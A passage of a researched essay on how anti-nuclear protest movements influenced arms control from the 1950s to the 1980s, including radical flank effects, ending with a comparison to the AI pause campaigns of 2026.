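In 1987 Moscow insisted that the INF Treaty cover West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, an older type with a range of 720 kilometres and warheads under American control. Chancellor Helmut Kohl's coalition had won the federal election that January, but his Christian Democrats lost votes while the Free Democrats, whose foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, was keener on disarmament, gained them. Kohl's adviser Horst Teltschik complained that people saw Genscher as the man of peace and the Christian Democrats as warmongers. The party lost more votes in state elections that spring, and Gassert and colleagues think these results convinced Kohl that he had to make a concession. On 26 August, against the wishes of his party's right wing, he promised to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had carried out their treaty.

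The election losses cannot fully explain Kohl's decision to give up the missiles, because on 4 June, after the state elections, he was still telling the Bundestag that they were not part of the negotiations. By August the missiles threatened to block the treaty, and the East German leader, Erich Honecker, was about to visit Bonn. Gorbachev had also done a great deal to change the public mood. In September 1983, 53 per cent of West Germans felt threatened by the East, and four years later 63 per cent saw no such threat. The peace marches had shrunk by then, though activists were planning blockades for the autumn and Kohl did not want to face them. His decision is good evidence that a government can give up a weapon partly for electoral reasons soon after winning an election, but weaker evidence that the movement was responsible.

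### Which party systems gave protest an opening

Anti-nuclear voters had the most influence where a government could lose its majority through a few defections. Dutch and West German parties won seats roughly in proportion to their votes, so governments needed coalitions. Genscher's party won only 9 per cent of the vote in 1987, but Kohl would have been outvoted if it had sided with the Social Democrats and Greens over the Pershing IAs. In the Netherlands, a handful of Christian Democrats could delay the missiles even though their party kept winning elections.

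Britain elected one member from each district, which gave Thatcher a majority of 144 seats on 44 per cent of the vote, so she did not need a coalition partner. Opponents of the missiles could not threaten her while they were divided between Labour and the Alliance. New Zealand elected its parliament in the same way, but Muldoon's majority was so small that one member of his own party could bring on an election.

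Reagan faced no more elections after November 1984, but members of the Congress that limited the MX missile did. American voters therefore had more influence on arms policy through Congress than through the choice of president, and they could use that influence without voting mainly on nuclear weapons.

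## Why protest rose and fell: crises, films and partial victories

Voters could pressure Congress over nuclear weapons only while enough of them cared, and their interest rose and fell sharply. The obvious reason is the changing danger of nuclear war, which is also the likeliest confounder in judging the protests' influence. If the danger moved leaders as well as protesters, it caused both the marches and the arms control decisions, and the marches did not cause the decisions.

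Danger could also influence arms control decisions through protest, if frightened people march and the marches push a government to do something it would not have done otherwise. Protest would then be one of the causes of the decision, even though the protest would not have happened without the danger. The dates of crises, protests and decisions would be similar whether danger influenced officials directly or through protest. A better test is to look for dangers that alarmed the public but not officials, or that officials knew about and the public did not.

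### Which dangers brought people out

| Event | What the public feared | Protest that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo test, 1954 | Fallout | Mass petition in Japan; SANE in the United States three years later |
| Berlin crisis and new Soviet tests, 1961 | War and fallout | Women Strike for Peace demonstrations in 60 American cities |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | War, for a few weeks | Decline |
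| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Radiation from power stations | Demonstrations against nuclear power; the Freeze appeal a year later |
| Official talk of nuclear war, 1981–82 | Nuclear war | New York rally, June 1982 |
| Soviet false alarm and Able Archer alert, 1983 | Nothing, because both were secret | None |

Fear of war alone is a poor guide to when people protested. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) compares American polls from the 1950s and 1960s. During the Korean War, as many as 76 per cent of Americans expected another world war within five years, but the Korean War fell between the first two upsurges of protest that Wittner identifies. In August 1959 only 19 per cent expected a world war, yet SANE was approaching its peak, and thousands of people attended its rally in Madison Square Garden the following May.

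The historian Paul Boyer notes in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that public opposition to nuclear testing weakened when tension with the Soviet Union rose and grew when tension eased. One possible reason is that many Americans rallied to their government when the threat seemed to come from Moscow, but could ask it to stop when the threat came from American tests.

The Cuban crisis fits this pattern. In a Gallup poll of 553 adults who had heard Kennedy's address, 84 per cent approved of his blockade. His approval rating rose from 61 per cent in mid-October 1962 to at least 74 per cent over the next three months. Researchers had interviewed people in two small Illinois communities that spring, and they interviewed 547 of them again around the end of the crisis. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week had risen from 28 to 65 per cent. Yet 45 per cent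 thought the crisis had made war less likely, while 28 per cent thought it had made war more likely. Two communities cannot represent the country, but national polls soon showed similar optimism. By April 1963 only 5 per cent of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure in either decade.

Fear declined after the Cuban missile crisis, the closest the world has come to nuclear war, and protest fell sharply within a year or so. The crisis may have made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to sign a test ban. If so, it is an alternative to protest as an explanation of the 1963 treaty, but it did not cause both the protest and the treaty.

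The nuclear powers' own tests created the danger of fallout, and each new series renewed public alarm. The 1954 tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, and the fishermen on the Lucky Dragon were 85 miles from one of the explosions. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was appearing in wheat and milk. American officials had known about the fallout since 1954 but kept testing for four more years. When Dulles recommended a halt, he cited foreign opinion rather than health. This suggests that fallout influenced the 1958 decision to stop testing mainly through the public's reaction to it.

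The Berlin crisis's effect on protest is harder to judge. In a September 1961 poll, 53 per cent of Americans expected a world war within five years. Kennedy had urged people to prepare shelters, and his administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. Women Strike for Peace, which began that year, soon brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities, and in February 1962 some 5,000 students went to Washington to oppose the arms race. But Khrushchev had resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, so the protesters may have feared fallout as much as war. Many of the students had also wanted a more active kind of protest since 1960, when they fell out with SANE.

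The accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to large demonstrations against nuclear power. Later that year Randall Forsberg first presented her proposal for a freeze on nuclear weapons at a meeting of Mobilization for Survival, which combined pacifists and environmentalists. Santese traces the revival of the American movement partly to this alliance. The accident is useful for testing whether protest influenced arms control, because it could have strengthened protest without giving Carter or Brezhnev a new reason to limit missiles. But no one knows how many Freeze supporters became active because of it.

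The talk of nuclear war in Reagan's first two years is the best evidence against treating protest as a symptom. Thomas Jones, a Pentagon official, said Americans could survive a nuclear war in holes covered with doors and earth, and that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it." In June 1981 Gallup found that 47 per cent of Americans thought a nuclear war with the Soviet Union was likely within ten years. Santese dates the Freeze campaign's growth beyond the usual pacifist and environmental circles to 1981. The campaign already existed, but the administration's language helped it recruit.

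Jones and his colleagues were worried by the Soviet arsenal, not by their own remarks, and wanted to build more weapons before negotiating. Reagan's staff, however, softened his language in the spring of 1982 in response to the public's fear, as their memos show.

Some of the dangers of 1983 were known only to officials. In late September a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missile launches. In early November, according to the film historian Deron Overpeck (2012) in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, the Soviet military nearly mistook Able Archer, a NATO exercise, for a nuclear attack. Neither event can have prompted protests, and the largest European marches came before the exercise. News of the Soviet alarm could have influenced Reagan's conciliatory speech in January 1984, if it reached him in time, but it cannot explain why he had begun to speak differently in April 1982.

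Crowd sizes did not follow expert judgments of danger either. In December 1983 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to destruction, from four minutes to midnight to three. By then the Freeze was losing support. According to Powell's master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), the share of Americans who expected a nuclear war had peaked in 1982. In Europe the crowds were largest in October 1983 because the American missiles were due within weeks, which gave opponents a date to organize around.

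### What a television film could do

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, its film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Janet Michaud, an anti-nuclear organizer, told the New York Times that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Freeze groups sent out kits for viewing parties and discussions. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American doctors' group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives also expected the film to move people, and attacked it for that reason. William Rusher, the publisher of National Review, predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

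The film cannot have caused the large demonstrations, because the New York rally took place 17 months earlier and the European ones the month before. It might have revived the American campaign, and two groups of researchers were able to test whether it did.

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples just before and after *The Day After* was broadcast, on the same evening. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, the network, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. The film did not transform opinions about arms or nuclear war or start a new campaign. The one surprising change was a gain for Reagan, as viewers rallied to the president. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, possibly from the same research, that found the same support for the Freeze before and after the film.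 Other news is unlikely to have affected a comparison made within one evening, but a survey taken that night would miss people who changed their minds over the following weeks.

For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. They argued that most pollsters had missed the film's effects by asking only about government policy. After the broadcast, their respondents, especially those who had watched, were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activity. But they also thought they had less chance of surviving a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one.

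Many of these changes appeared both in people who had seen the film and in people who had not. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, which is plausible. But the West German parliament approved the Euromissiles two days after the broadcast, and the Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva talks the next day. This news could have made anyone gloomier about nuclear war. The researchers had no group that had escaped the publicity, so they could not separate its effect from that of the news.

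Their findings are compatible with the telephone surveys, because a person can be frightened and intend to act, yet keep the same opinion about a freeze and do nothing. Powell discusses a 1986 study that helps to explain this, based on surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. The researchers separated concern, meaning frequent worry about nuclear war, from despair, the belief that annihilation was likely and humanity would not survive. Concerned students tended to be interested in politics and willing to take part, while despairing students tended to withdraw. A student's level of concern did not predict the level of despair. A correlation among teenagers does not show that despair keeps people from marching, but it gives campaigners reason to doubt that more frightening pictures will produce more activists.

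Carl Sagan had faced the same difficulty three weeks earlier, when he described nuclear winter in Parade, a newspaper supplement with about 80 million readers. He warned readers that neither sheltering at home nor fleeing to New Zealand would save them, then invited them to write to Reagan and Andropov.

The film may have mattered more to Reagan. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October records that he watched a tape at Camp David and that it "left me greatly depressed". He could not say whether it would help the "anti nukes", but he concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Gizmodo reports that Reagan took the film as support for the policy he already had. The diary fits Gizmodo's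 account better, since he had been asking Congress to pay for a deterrent. Overpeck also finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy, and Reagan kept insisting that the new missiles go to Europe. The film may have made him more eager for talks without changing his mind about weapons.

If it did, the movement can claim a little credit. Edward Hume, who wrote the script, drew on books by the campaigners Helen Caldicott and Jonathan Schell and on a documentary that activists had shown at Freeze meetings. But an ABC executive had the idea during Carter's presidency, after he saw *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant.

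### The collapse after 1963

Protest declined faster after the Limited Test Ban Treaty than it did in the 1980s, and Boyer documents the earlier decline well for the United States. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Magazines also published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons.

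Some writers blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people protect themselves from an unbearable threat by "psychic numbing", as survivors of Hiroshima had done. Boyer thinks both ideas have some truth but cannot explain the timing, because the arms industry and the threat of annihilation were there in 1960 as well as in 1965. The same reasoning rules out the size of the arsenals, which kept growing while the public lost interest. He offers five other reasons:

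- People thought the risk had fallen. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and the superpowers were on better terms.
- The danger became less immediate. Tests moved underground, where no one could film a mushroom cloud, and novelists and film-makers lost interest too.
- Civilian nuclear power gave the atom a better reputation. Officials promised cheap electricity and medical advances, and 37 plants were running by 1973.
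- Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence held that each side's weapons would stop the other from using its own.
- The Vietnam War took over the attention of activists and the press, while young radicals came to see the bomb as one symptom of a corrupt society.

Boyer does not rank these reasons, but their dates help show when each one mattered. Nuclear power expanded from the middle of the decade, the government made deterrence theory the public basis of its strategy towards the decade's end, and the United States escalated the war in Vietnam in February 1965. The student union had already closed by then. One student group in Wisconsin dropped the nuclear issue for Vietnam in the autumn of 1963, but most of the early decline must have come from lower risk and lost immediacy. The other three reasons better explain why the quiet lasted until the late 1970s.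 In 1969, when Gallup asked people to name the country's two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war.

Smith's polls suggest that lower risk came before the treaty, since fear of war was already unusually low in April 1963, four months before the signing. The treaty then removed the fallout and gave campaigners something to celebrate. Even the radical Students for a Democratic Society, the leading organization of the student left, cited the treaty in a 1963 manifesto as evidence that Kennedy's administration wanted to avoid nuclear war. The group turned to poverty and American intervention abroad.

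### Four causes of decline

Writers on both declines mention perceived victory, lower danger, exhaustion or division, and capture by politicians. These explanations can be compared across the two episodes.

Perceived victory explains much of the first decline and much less of the second. The Freeze campaign never got a freeze, and its support had begun to slip years before the INF Treaty. In October 1982, a week before nine states voted on a freeze, the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* reported that some people already thought the movement had fizzled. After the referendums, a poll for TIME found that 32 per cent of Americans saw the movement as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 per cent in June. More than half thought it consisted mostly of people who had often joined protests before. The share who believed the country had enough nuclear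 weapons to protect itself fell from 71 per cent in October to 59 per cent in the new poll. The campaign had won eight of the nine state votes in between, and Reagan had claimed that foreign agents were behind it.

The marches in Western Europe shrank between 1983 and 1987, after the missiles had arrived and before anyone had agreed to remove them, so victory did not cause the decline. Defeat probably discouraged some people, and Gorbachev reassured others.

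A drop in perceived danger fits both episodes better. Americans' expectation of war fell before the 1963 treaty and again after 1982. The second decline began before the superpowers had reached any agreement, while relations between them were still very bad. Santese attributes it to SDI and Reagan's change of tone. If she is right, the movement lost supporters partly because it had made the president sound more like them. NATO governments had hoped their missile offers would have a similar effect.

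Internal division is a weaker explanation because it did not always lead to decline. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd accused SANE of harbouring communists. Its leaders barred communists from membership, several directors resigned, and its student branch broke away. Activism then increased, as the students formed new groups and organized more marches. A second quarrel in 1967, over how far to work with radical opponents of the Vietnam War, drove out Norman Cousins and the executive director and left SANE greatly weakened. But by then most of the public had lost interest in nuclear weapons, and SANE had already turned its attention to the war. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament and nuclear tests came ninth on an agenda that was otherwise mostly about Vietnam.

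Exhaustion is harder to measure. The Freeze's local groups had spent two years collecting signatures, lobbying and campaigning, and many volunteers must have been tired by 1984. Yearly membership and donation figures could show whether they left before Reagan's re-election, as fear of war was fading, or after it, once they had lost.

The idea that politicians captured the movement applies mainly to the Freeze. Until early 1982 the American press had treated the Freeze as a minor counterpart of the European movement. The Washington Post was discussing mass protest over defence the day after Senators Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, so the politicians helped to make the campaign prominent. They also weakened the proposal to get it through the House, and once the Democrats had put it in their 1984 platform, Mondale's defeat looked like the campaign's defeat too. But the movement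 of the early 1960s shrank faster without a party taking it over, so capture is not needed to explain why people stopped marching. The nearest equivalent then was Cousins's work on President Kennedy's campaign to ratify the test ban treaty, which lasted only a few months.

### What the decline cost

Boyer reports that the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five before, some with weapons fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier period includes a moratorium of almost three years. But underground testing continued with little public objection. The physicist Bernard Feld called the 1963 test ban treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

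The superpowers also improved their missiles, and the United States began fitting some with multiple warheads, as many as 16 on one missile. SALT I did not limit these warheads. Jerome Wiesner, the provost of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in 1967 that few people seemed to care about missile defence either way. Within two years people were protesting against the interceptor sites planned for their suburbs, which supports Boyer's point about immediacy. Multiple warheads went inside missiles that were already in distant silos or at sea, and they provoked no similar protest.

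Continued protest might not have stopped them. The much larger movement of the 1980s did not stop new American bombers and submarines, and Khrushchev resumed testing in 1961 while Western campaigners were still marching. But the decline of protest certainly removed a reason for politicians to hesitate.

The movement kept more of its influence after the protests of the 1980s faded than it had after earlier waves. The West German government avoided a public debate over new short-range missiles even though the marches had shrunk, because it remembered the last one. Congress stopped American nuclear tests in 1992 without large protests. Governments can keep responding to a movement for some years after it fades, especially if they expect it to return.

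### How far protest was a cause in its own right

Protest grew large mostly because of nuclear danger. Without fallout there would probably have been no mass campaign for a test ban, and without the talk of nuclear war in 1981 the Freeze might have remained a proposal known mainly to pacifists.

But danger did not push officials and the public in the same direction at the same time, as a simple confounder would. In 1958 and 1982 American officials changed course partly because the public's fear worried them, and they would otherwise have continued testing or delayed talks. In 1963 danger may have influenced the leaders more directly, through the Cuban crisis, so the evidence that protest mattered is weaker. The secret alarms of 1983 could also have directly influenced Reagan's speech of January 1984.

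Fear also does not determine what people ask for. Frightened Americans supported a blockade during the Cuban crisis, and some Americans rallied to Reagan after *The Day After*. Reagan saw the same film that activists were showing at their viewing parties, found it just as distressing, and concluded that the United States needed its deterrent. Organizers turned fear into specific demands. The 1958 marchers asked for an end to tests because campaigners had made that the demand, and Forsberg had written her appeal for a freeze before Reagan was elected.

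## Did civil disobedience help or harm the wider movement?

Most anti-nuclear campaigners marched, signed petitions and voted, but a minority broke the law by sitting down in roads, blocking the gates of bases or damaging weapons, and expected to be arrested. Many moderates feared that this would turn the public against the whole movement. The militants thought governments could easily ignore orderly crowds.

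### How radicals can help or hurt moderates

In *Radical Flank Effects*, the American sociologist Herbert Haines defines the term as the good (positive) or harm (negative) that radical groups do to the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate ones. Which groups count as radical depends on how legitimate an audience considers their aims, language and tactics.

Haines developed the idea in a 1988 book on the American civil rights movement. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) explains that Haines studied the money that seven organizations, from the cautious National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, received from outside donors between 1952 and 1970. The moderate groups' income rose from 1957, while the most radical groups' income fell after 1965. Haines concluded that radicals had made white donors more willing to support the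 moderates. But 46 per cent of the income figures were estimates or missing, and donors might have given more anyway as civil rights became a national issue.

He also pointed to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Congress passed both during a racial crisis, and both met demands that moderate organizations had made for years.

Radicals could help moderates in two main ways. They might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or create a crisis that officials settle by negotiating with the moderates. Radicals could also harm the movement if the public blames all of it for what a few people did, if the authorities punish everyone, or if potential supporters stay away.

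Studies of other movements offer little support for the idea that radicals help. Chenoweth and Schock (2017), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, cite William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945, in which the presence of militant organizations did not make less militant ones more likely to succeed. Their own study covers 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns worldwide. Armed groups active at the same time did not directly help or harm a campaign's chances, but campaigns alongside them attracted fewer participants, and lower participation was associated with failure. However, these campaigns sought to overthrow governments or win independence, and the effects of armed groups on them are a poor guide to the effects of a sit-down in Whitehall.

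### What the experiments and surveys measured

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics but gave everyone the same description of the second, moderate group.

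The first experiment was about animal rights. In the radical version, activists blocked traffic, threw animal blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. In the moderate version, they held marches and teach-ins. People who had read the radical version gave the moderate group an average support score of 5.25, compared with 5.01 from those who had read the moderate version. In the second experiment, on climate change, the scores were 73 and 69. Both gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). In the first experiment, the radical group lost more support than the moderate group gained, as its own score fell from 3.94 to 2.99.

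Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group but not for climate policies, and radical aims made little difference. The moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison, and people identified with it more. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. With a longer gap, people might have remembered only that the movement contained vandals.

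Social Change Lab, a British research group, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a small group that wanted to end new oil and gas licences, disrupted traffic for a week by climbing gantries over the M25 motorway around London. YouGov polled 1,741 people before the protests and 1,415 of them afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organization, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

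The study had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit took place in the same fortnight. The better evidence is that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. But someone who followed climate news closely that week might have done both even without the motorway protest. The researchers reply that if general interest in the subject were the explanation, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil would also have been linked to greater support for climate policies, and it was not. That is a reasonable answer, but it also means that the help for Friends of the Earth did not extend to the policies it wanted. The study was later published in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Brent Simpson also led the earlier experiments,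 so the two results are not fully independent.

Other studies have not found the same thing. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 people in France. Reading about extreme protests lowered support for the activists and for climate policies, and did not increase support for a moderate group. In Germany, *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) compared a climate demonstration in a park with one that blocked the street beside it. People thought worse of the blockade but supported the protesters' demands just as much. However, the volunteers were unusually sympathetic to begin with, rating the park demonstration 8 out of 11 on average.

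The effect may also depend on the audience and fade over time. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, analysed German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. When coverage of the road-blocking group Last Generation increased, articles soon became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future, as did comments on left-leaning news sites, but these gains did not last. Comments on right-leaning sites became more hostile.

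These studies measure what people think of activists, usually within minutes or weeks, rather than whether a government changes its policy. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) come closer to the policy question in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*. They think it impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests, although Britain's Labour government has adopted the ban on new licences that Just Stop Oil wanted. The previous Conservative government used the group against its opponents. One minister called Labour "the political wing of Just Stop Oil", and the government cited the group to justify new laws against protest. Politicians can therefore create guilt by association, which participants in experiments do not encounter.

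### The Committee of 100

The British anti-nuclear movement divided over civil disobedience in 1960. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and president of CND, helped found the Committee of 100 to organize mass law-breaking, and resigned the presidency as a result. CND's chairman, Canon John Collins, wanted to win over the public and the Labour Party by lawful means.

In February 1961 several thousand people sat down outside the Ministry of Defence, and the police let them stay. That September, a magistrate sent Russell, aged 89, to prison for a week. Days later the police arrested more than 1,300 people at a banned sit-down in Trafalgar Square. In December the committee tried to occupy air bases. The government prosecuted six organizers under the Official Secrets Act, and all went to prison, most for 18 months.

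The arrests brought the cause a great deal of publicity and did not keep people away from CND's own marches, which were at their largest in the early 1960s. But the Trafalgar Square sit-down took place during the Berlin crisis, about two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Fear of fallout and war probably explains much of the turnout at both the sit-downs and the marches.

The best evidence of harm would be Labour's reversal on unilateral disarmament, which its conference backed in October 1960 and rejected a year later, after the sit-downs had begun. But trade union leaders controlled most of the votes, and the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, had campaigned hard to overturn the decision. The Committee of 100 may have made his task easier, but he would have fought the policy anyway.

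The prosecutions more obviously damaged the committee itself. A sit-down of thousands depends on people who will risk a fine or a night in a cell, and far fewer will risk 18 months in prison.

### Greenham Common

The Greenham Common protest began lawfully. In September 1981, 36 women walked from Cardiff to the air base in Berkshire where NATO planned to put 96 cruise missiles, and asked for a televised debate with the government. When they did not get one, some stayed and set up a camp. In February 1982 they made it women-only. The next month 250 women blockaded the base, and police arrested 34 of them, according to *Calling to Halt*.

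The women also staged protests that were hard to portray as threatening. In December 1982, 30,000 of them linked arms around the nine-mile fence and decorated it with flowers, paintings and pictures of babies. On another occasion, 200 women dressed as teddy bears and other furry animals trespassed on the base for a picnic.

This does not fit Haines's model neatly, because the same camp organized both the blockades and the peaceful mass gathering. Many of the women also had links with CND, so there was no break like Russell's. Supporters who did not want to be arrested could join hands at the fence, and far more people did so than blocked the gates.

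Little evidence suggests that the camp drove people away from the wider movement. CND's membership grew from 9,000 in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985, although members often gave "Thatcher" or "Reagan" as their reason for joining. In January 1983, a month after the women surrounded the base, most people polled in Britain still opposed the American missiles. That majority had gone by May, but the pollsters asked about the missiles, not the women. To separate Greenham's effect from that of the election campaign and other news, they would have had to ask the same people about CND before and after a blockade, as YouGov did with Friends of the Earth.

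The camp did not stop the missiles, but it remained for nineteen years in all.

### Hammers and blockades in America

The Plowshares movement took its name from the biblical promise that people will beat their swords into ploughshares. In September 1980 eight activists, including the Catholic priest Daniel Berrigan and his brother Philip, entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania. They hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads and poured blood on documents. Courts sentenced some participants in this and later actions to several years in prison.

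Of the four cases, the Plowshares break-in is closest to the radical tactics in the American experiments, since the activists damaged property and used blood. If the experiments are a guide, people who disliked the activists might have found a freeze petition more reasonable by comparison, but only if they thought about both at once. The freeze campaign still had its first success two months later, in Massachusetts, but probably few of those voters were thinking of the Berrigans.

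The Plowshares prison sentences may have mattered more to activists than to voters. In an opinion piece for CounterPunch, Howard Lisnoff, who canvassed for the Freeze in Rhode Island, recalls that a few people risked arrest at local protests. He calls Plowshares "a cautionary tale" because the risk of years in jail was real.

In June 1982, protesters in New York used both a mass rally and civil disobedience. Two days after the rally in Central Park, demonstrators sat down outside the United Nations missions of the five nuclear powers, and police arrested more than 1,600 of them. By targeting the Soviet and Chinese missions as well as the Western ones, the organizers made it harder to accuse them of taking Moscow's side.

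According to Martin, press reports of the rally praised its orderliness and compared it favourably with the protests of the 1960s. "It's not just the hippies and crazies anymore," one marcher told the New York Times. The marchers already looked moderate beside the radicals Americans remembered from the Vietnam years, so the movement did not need the blockades to make it look moderate. The blockades do not seem to have damaged that image either, since the Freeze won nearly all its referendums that November.

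### Did officials give way because of the radicals?

None of this shows that civil disobedience changed nuclear policy. That would require evidence that officials made concessions to moderates because they feared the radicals would otherwise gain ground. The statements that best support the movement's influence concern other pressures. Dulles worried about foreign opinion, Shultz about Congress, and the allied ministers Weinberger dealt with about demonstrations and their own parliaments. Adrian Fisher said pickets helped delay Kennedy's atmospheric tests, but picketing the White House was legal.

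Kohl's promise in August 1987 to scrap the Pershing IA missiles comes closest to a case of a government rewarding moderates for being easier to deal with, because he did not want to face the blockades that activists were planning for that autumn. But he also had electoral and diplomatic reasons, and even if the blockades influenced him, he was trying to avoid them, not reward moderates.

A radical flank effect on nuclear policy is therefore possible but has not been demonstrated. The British Cabinet and Home Office papers on the Committee of 100 and Greenham would be a good place to test for it. A record of a minister recommending a meeting with CND's leaders in order to isolate the sit-down protesters would be strong evidence of a positive effect, while a record of a minister welcoming the sit-downs as a way to discredit CND would be evidence of a negative one.

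### Was the Freeze too respectable?

Bradford Martin argues in *Calling to Halt* that the Freeze suffered because it had no militant wing. When politicians weakened its resolution and then voted for the MX missile, no one was ready to block their offices or otherwise punish them for betraying the moderates. In his view, this encouraged politicians to adopt the campaign's language without making substantial concessions.

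The campaign deliberately sought to appear respectable. At a conference in Washington in March 1981, some activists wanted to attack American militarism and intervention abroad as well as the arms race, but the majority chose a single demand and slow work in local communities. Forsberg said she wanted the movement to be "very middle class". Harold Willens, its Californian backer, told the national coordinator to "scrap the 1960s retreads".

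This approach won the Freeze support in places where a militant campaign would have struggled. In March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 towns passed freeze resolutions, and the North Carolina house of representatives approved one that failed in the state senate by one vote. Dean Smith, the state's most famous basketball coach, recorded television messages in support. A militant wing might also have led sympathetic members of Congress to keep their distance, especially after Reagan blamed foreign agents for the movement.

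Martin also understates the amount of direct action. The Plowshares activists and the people arrested in New York were part of the wider American movement, though not of the Freeze campaign. He could fairly answer that they were not working with the campaign's lobbyists and did not act when Congress was voting, but Britain had a much more prominent militant wing than the United States, and its government still took the missiles on time.

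Lisnoff is more convincing when he argues that politicians could support the Freeze while giving up little. He remembers a worker from a nuclear submarine yard happily signing the petition, and he thinks the man did so because it required no sacrifice. Members of Congress could vote for the resolution almost as easily. But the weakness was in the campaign's demand rather than its polite methods. The campaign would have been much harder to co-opt, without anyone having to be arrested, if it had judged members only by their votes on money for the MX missile.

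## Do AI pause campaigns have what the anti-nuclear movements had?

On 20 October 2026 activists in 50 American cities and college campuses demanded a freeze on artificial intelligence (AI) development until the public and Congress had set rules for the technology, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The organizer was Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and labour unions had launched in August.

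Other groups ask for different things. PauseAI, which began protesting in 2023, wants companies to stop developing the most advanced systems. Stop the AI Race wants the United States and China to sign a treaty against superintelligence, AI that exceeds human mental abilities. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the British group Pull The Plug announced a London march for 5 December and asked for democratic oversight and regulation. StopAI, a small group in San Francisco, has blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of its members. The radical flank experiments suggest such tactics could make PauseAI look more reasonable without winning support for a pause.

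Crowds at AI pause protests are still tiny by anti-nuclear standards. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at a software conference in September, and about the same number stood outside an OpenAI office on 20 October. A Greek news report, Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), put the crowd outside OpenAI's headquarters on 14 November at about 150, a thousandth of the Aldermaston marches at their height, with rallies announced in some 20 cities worldwide. In London, more than 300 people marched in February and hundreds marched again later in the year, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

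The Freeze campaign also began small, and took two years to get from Forsberg's appeal to the New York rally. The anti-nuclear movements owed much of their influence to conditions they had not created, so it matters which of those conditions AI campaigners also have.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Fallout | Break-ins by AI systems; data centres | Partly, and increasingly |
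| A simple demand | Stop testing; no new missiles | Pause, treaty or regulation | Partly |
| Governments that own the technology and face voters | Yes, in the West | Private companies own it | No |
| A legislature that controls the money | Congress and the MX | Investors pay | No, though towns can refuse data centres |
| Allied governments under pressure | NATO needed European bases | Companies need no ally's consent | No |
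| A rival willing to reciprocate | Khrushchev in 1958, Gorbachev from 1985 | China offers talks but no pause | Not yet |
| A way to verify | Satellites, seismic stations | Possibly by tracking chips | Not yet |

### Harm and the demand

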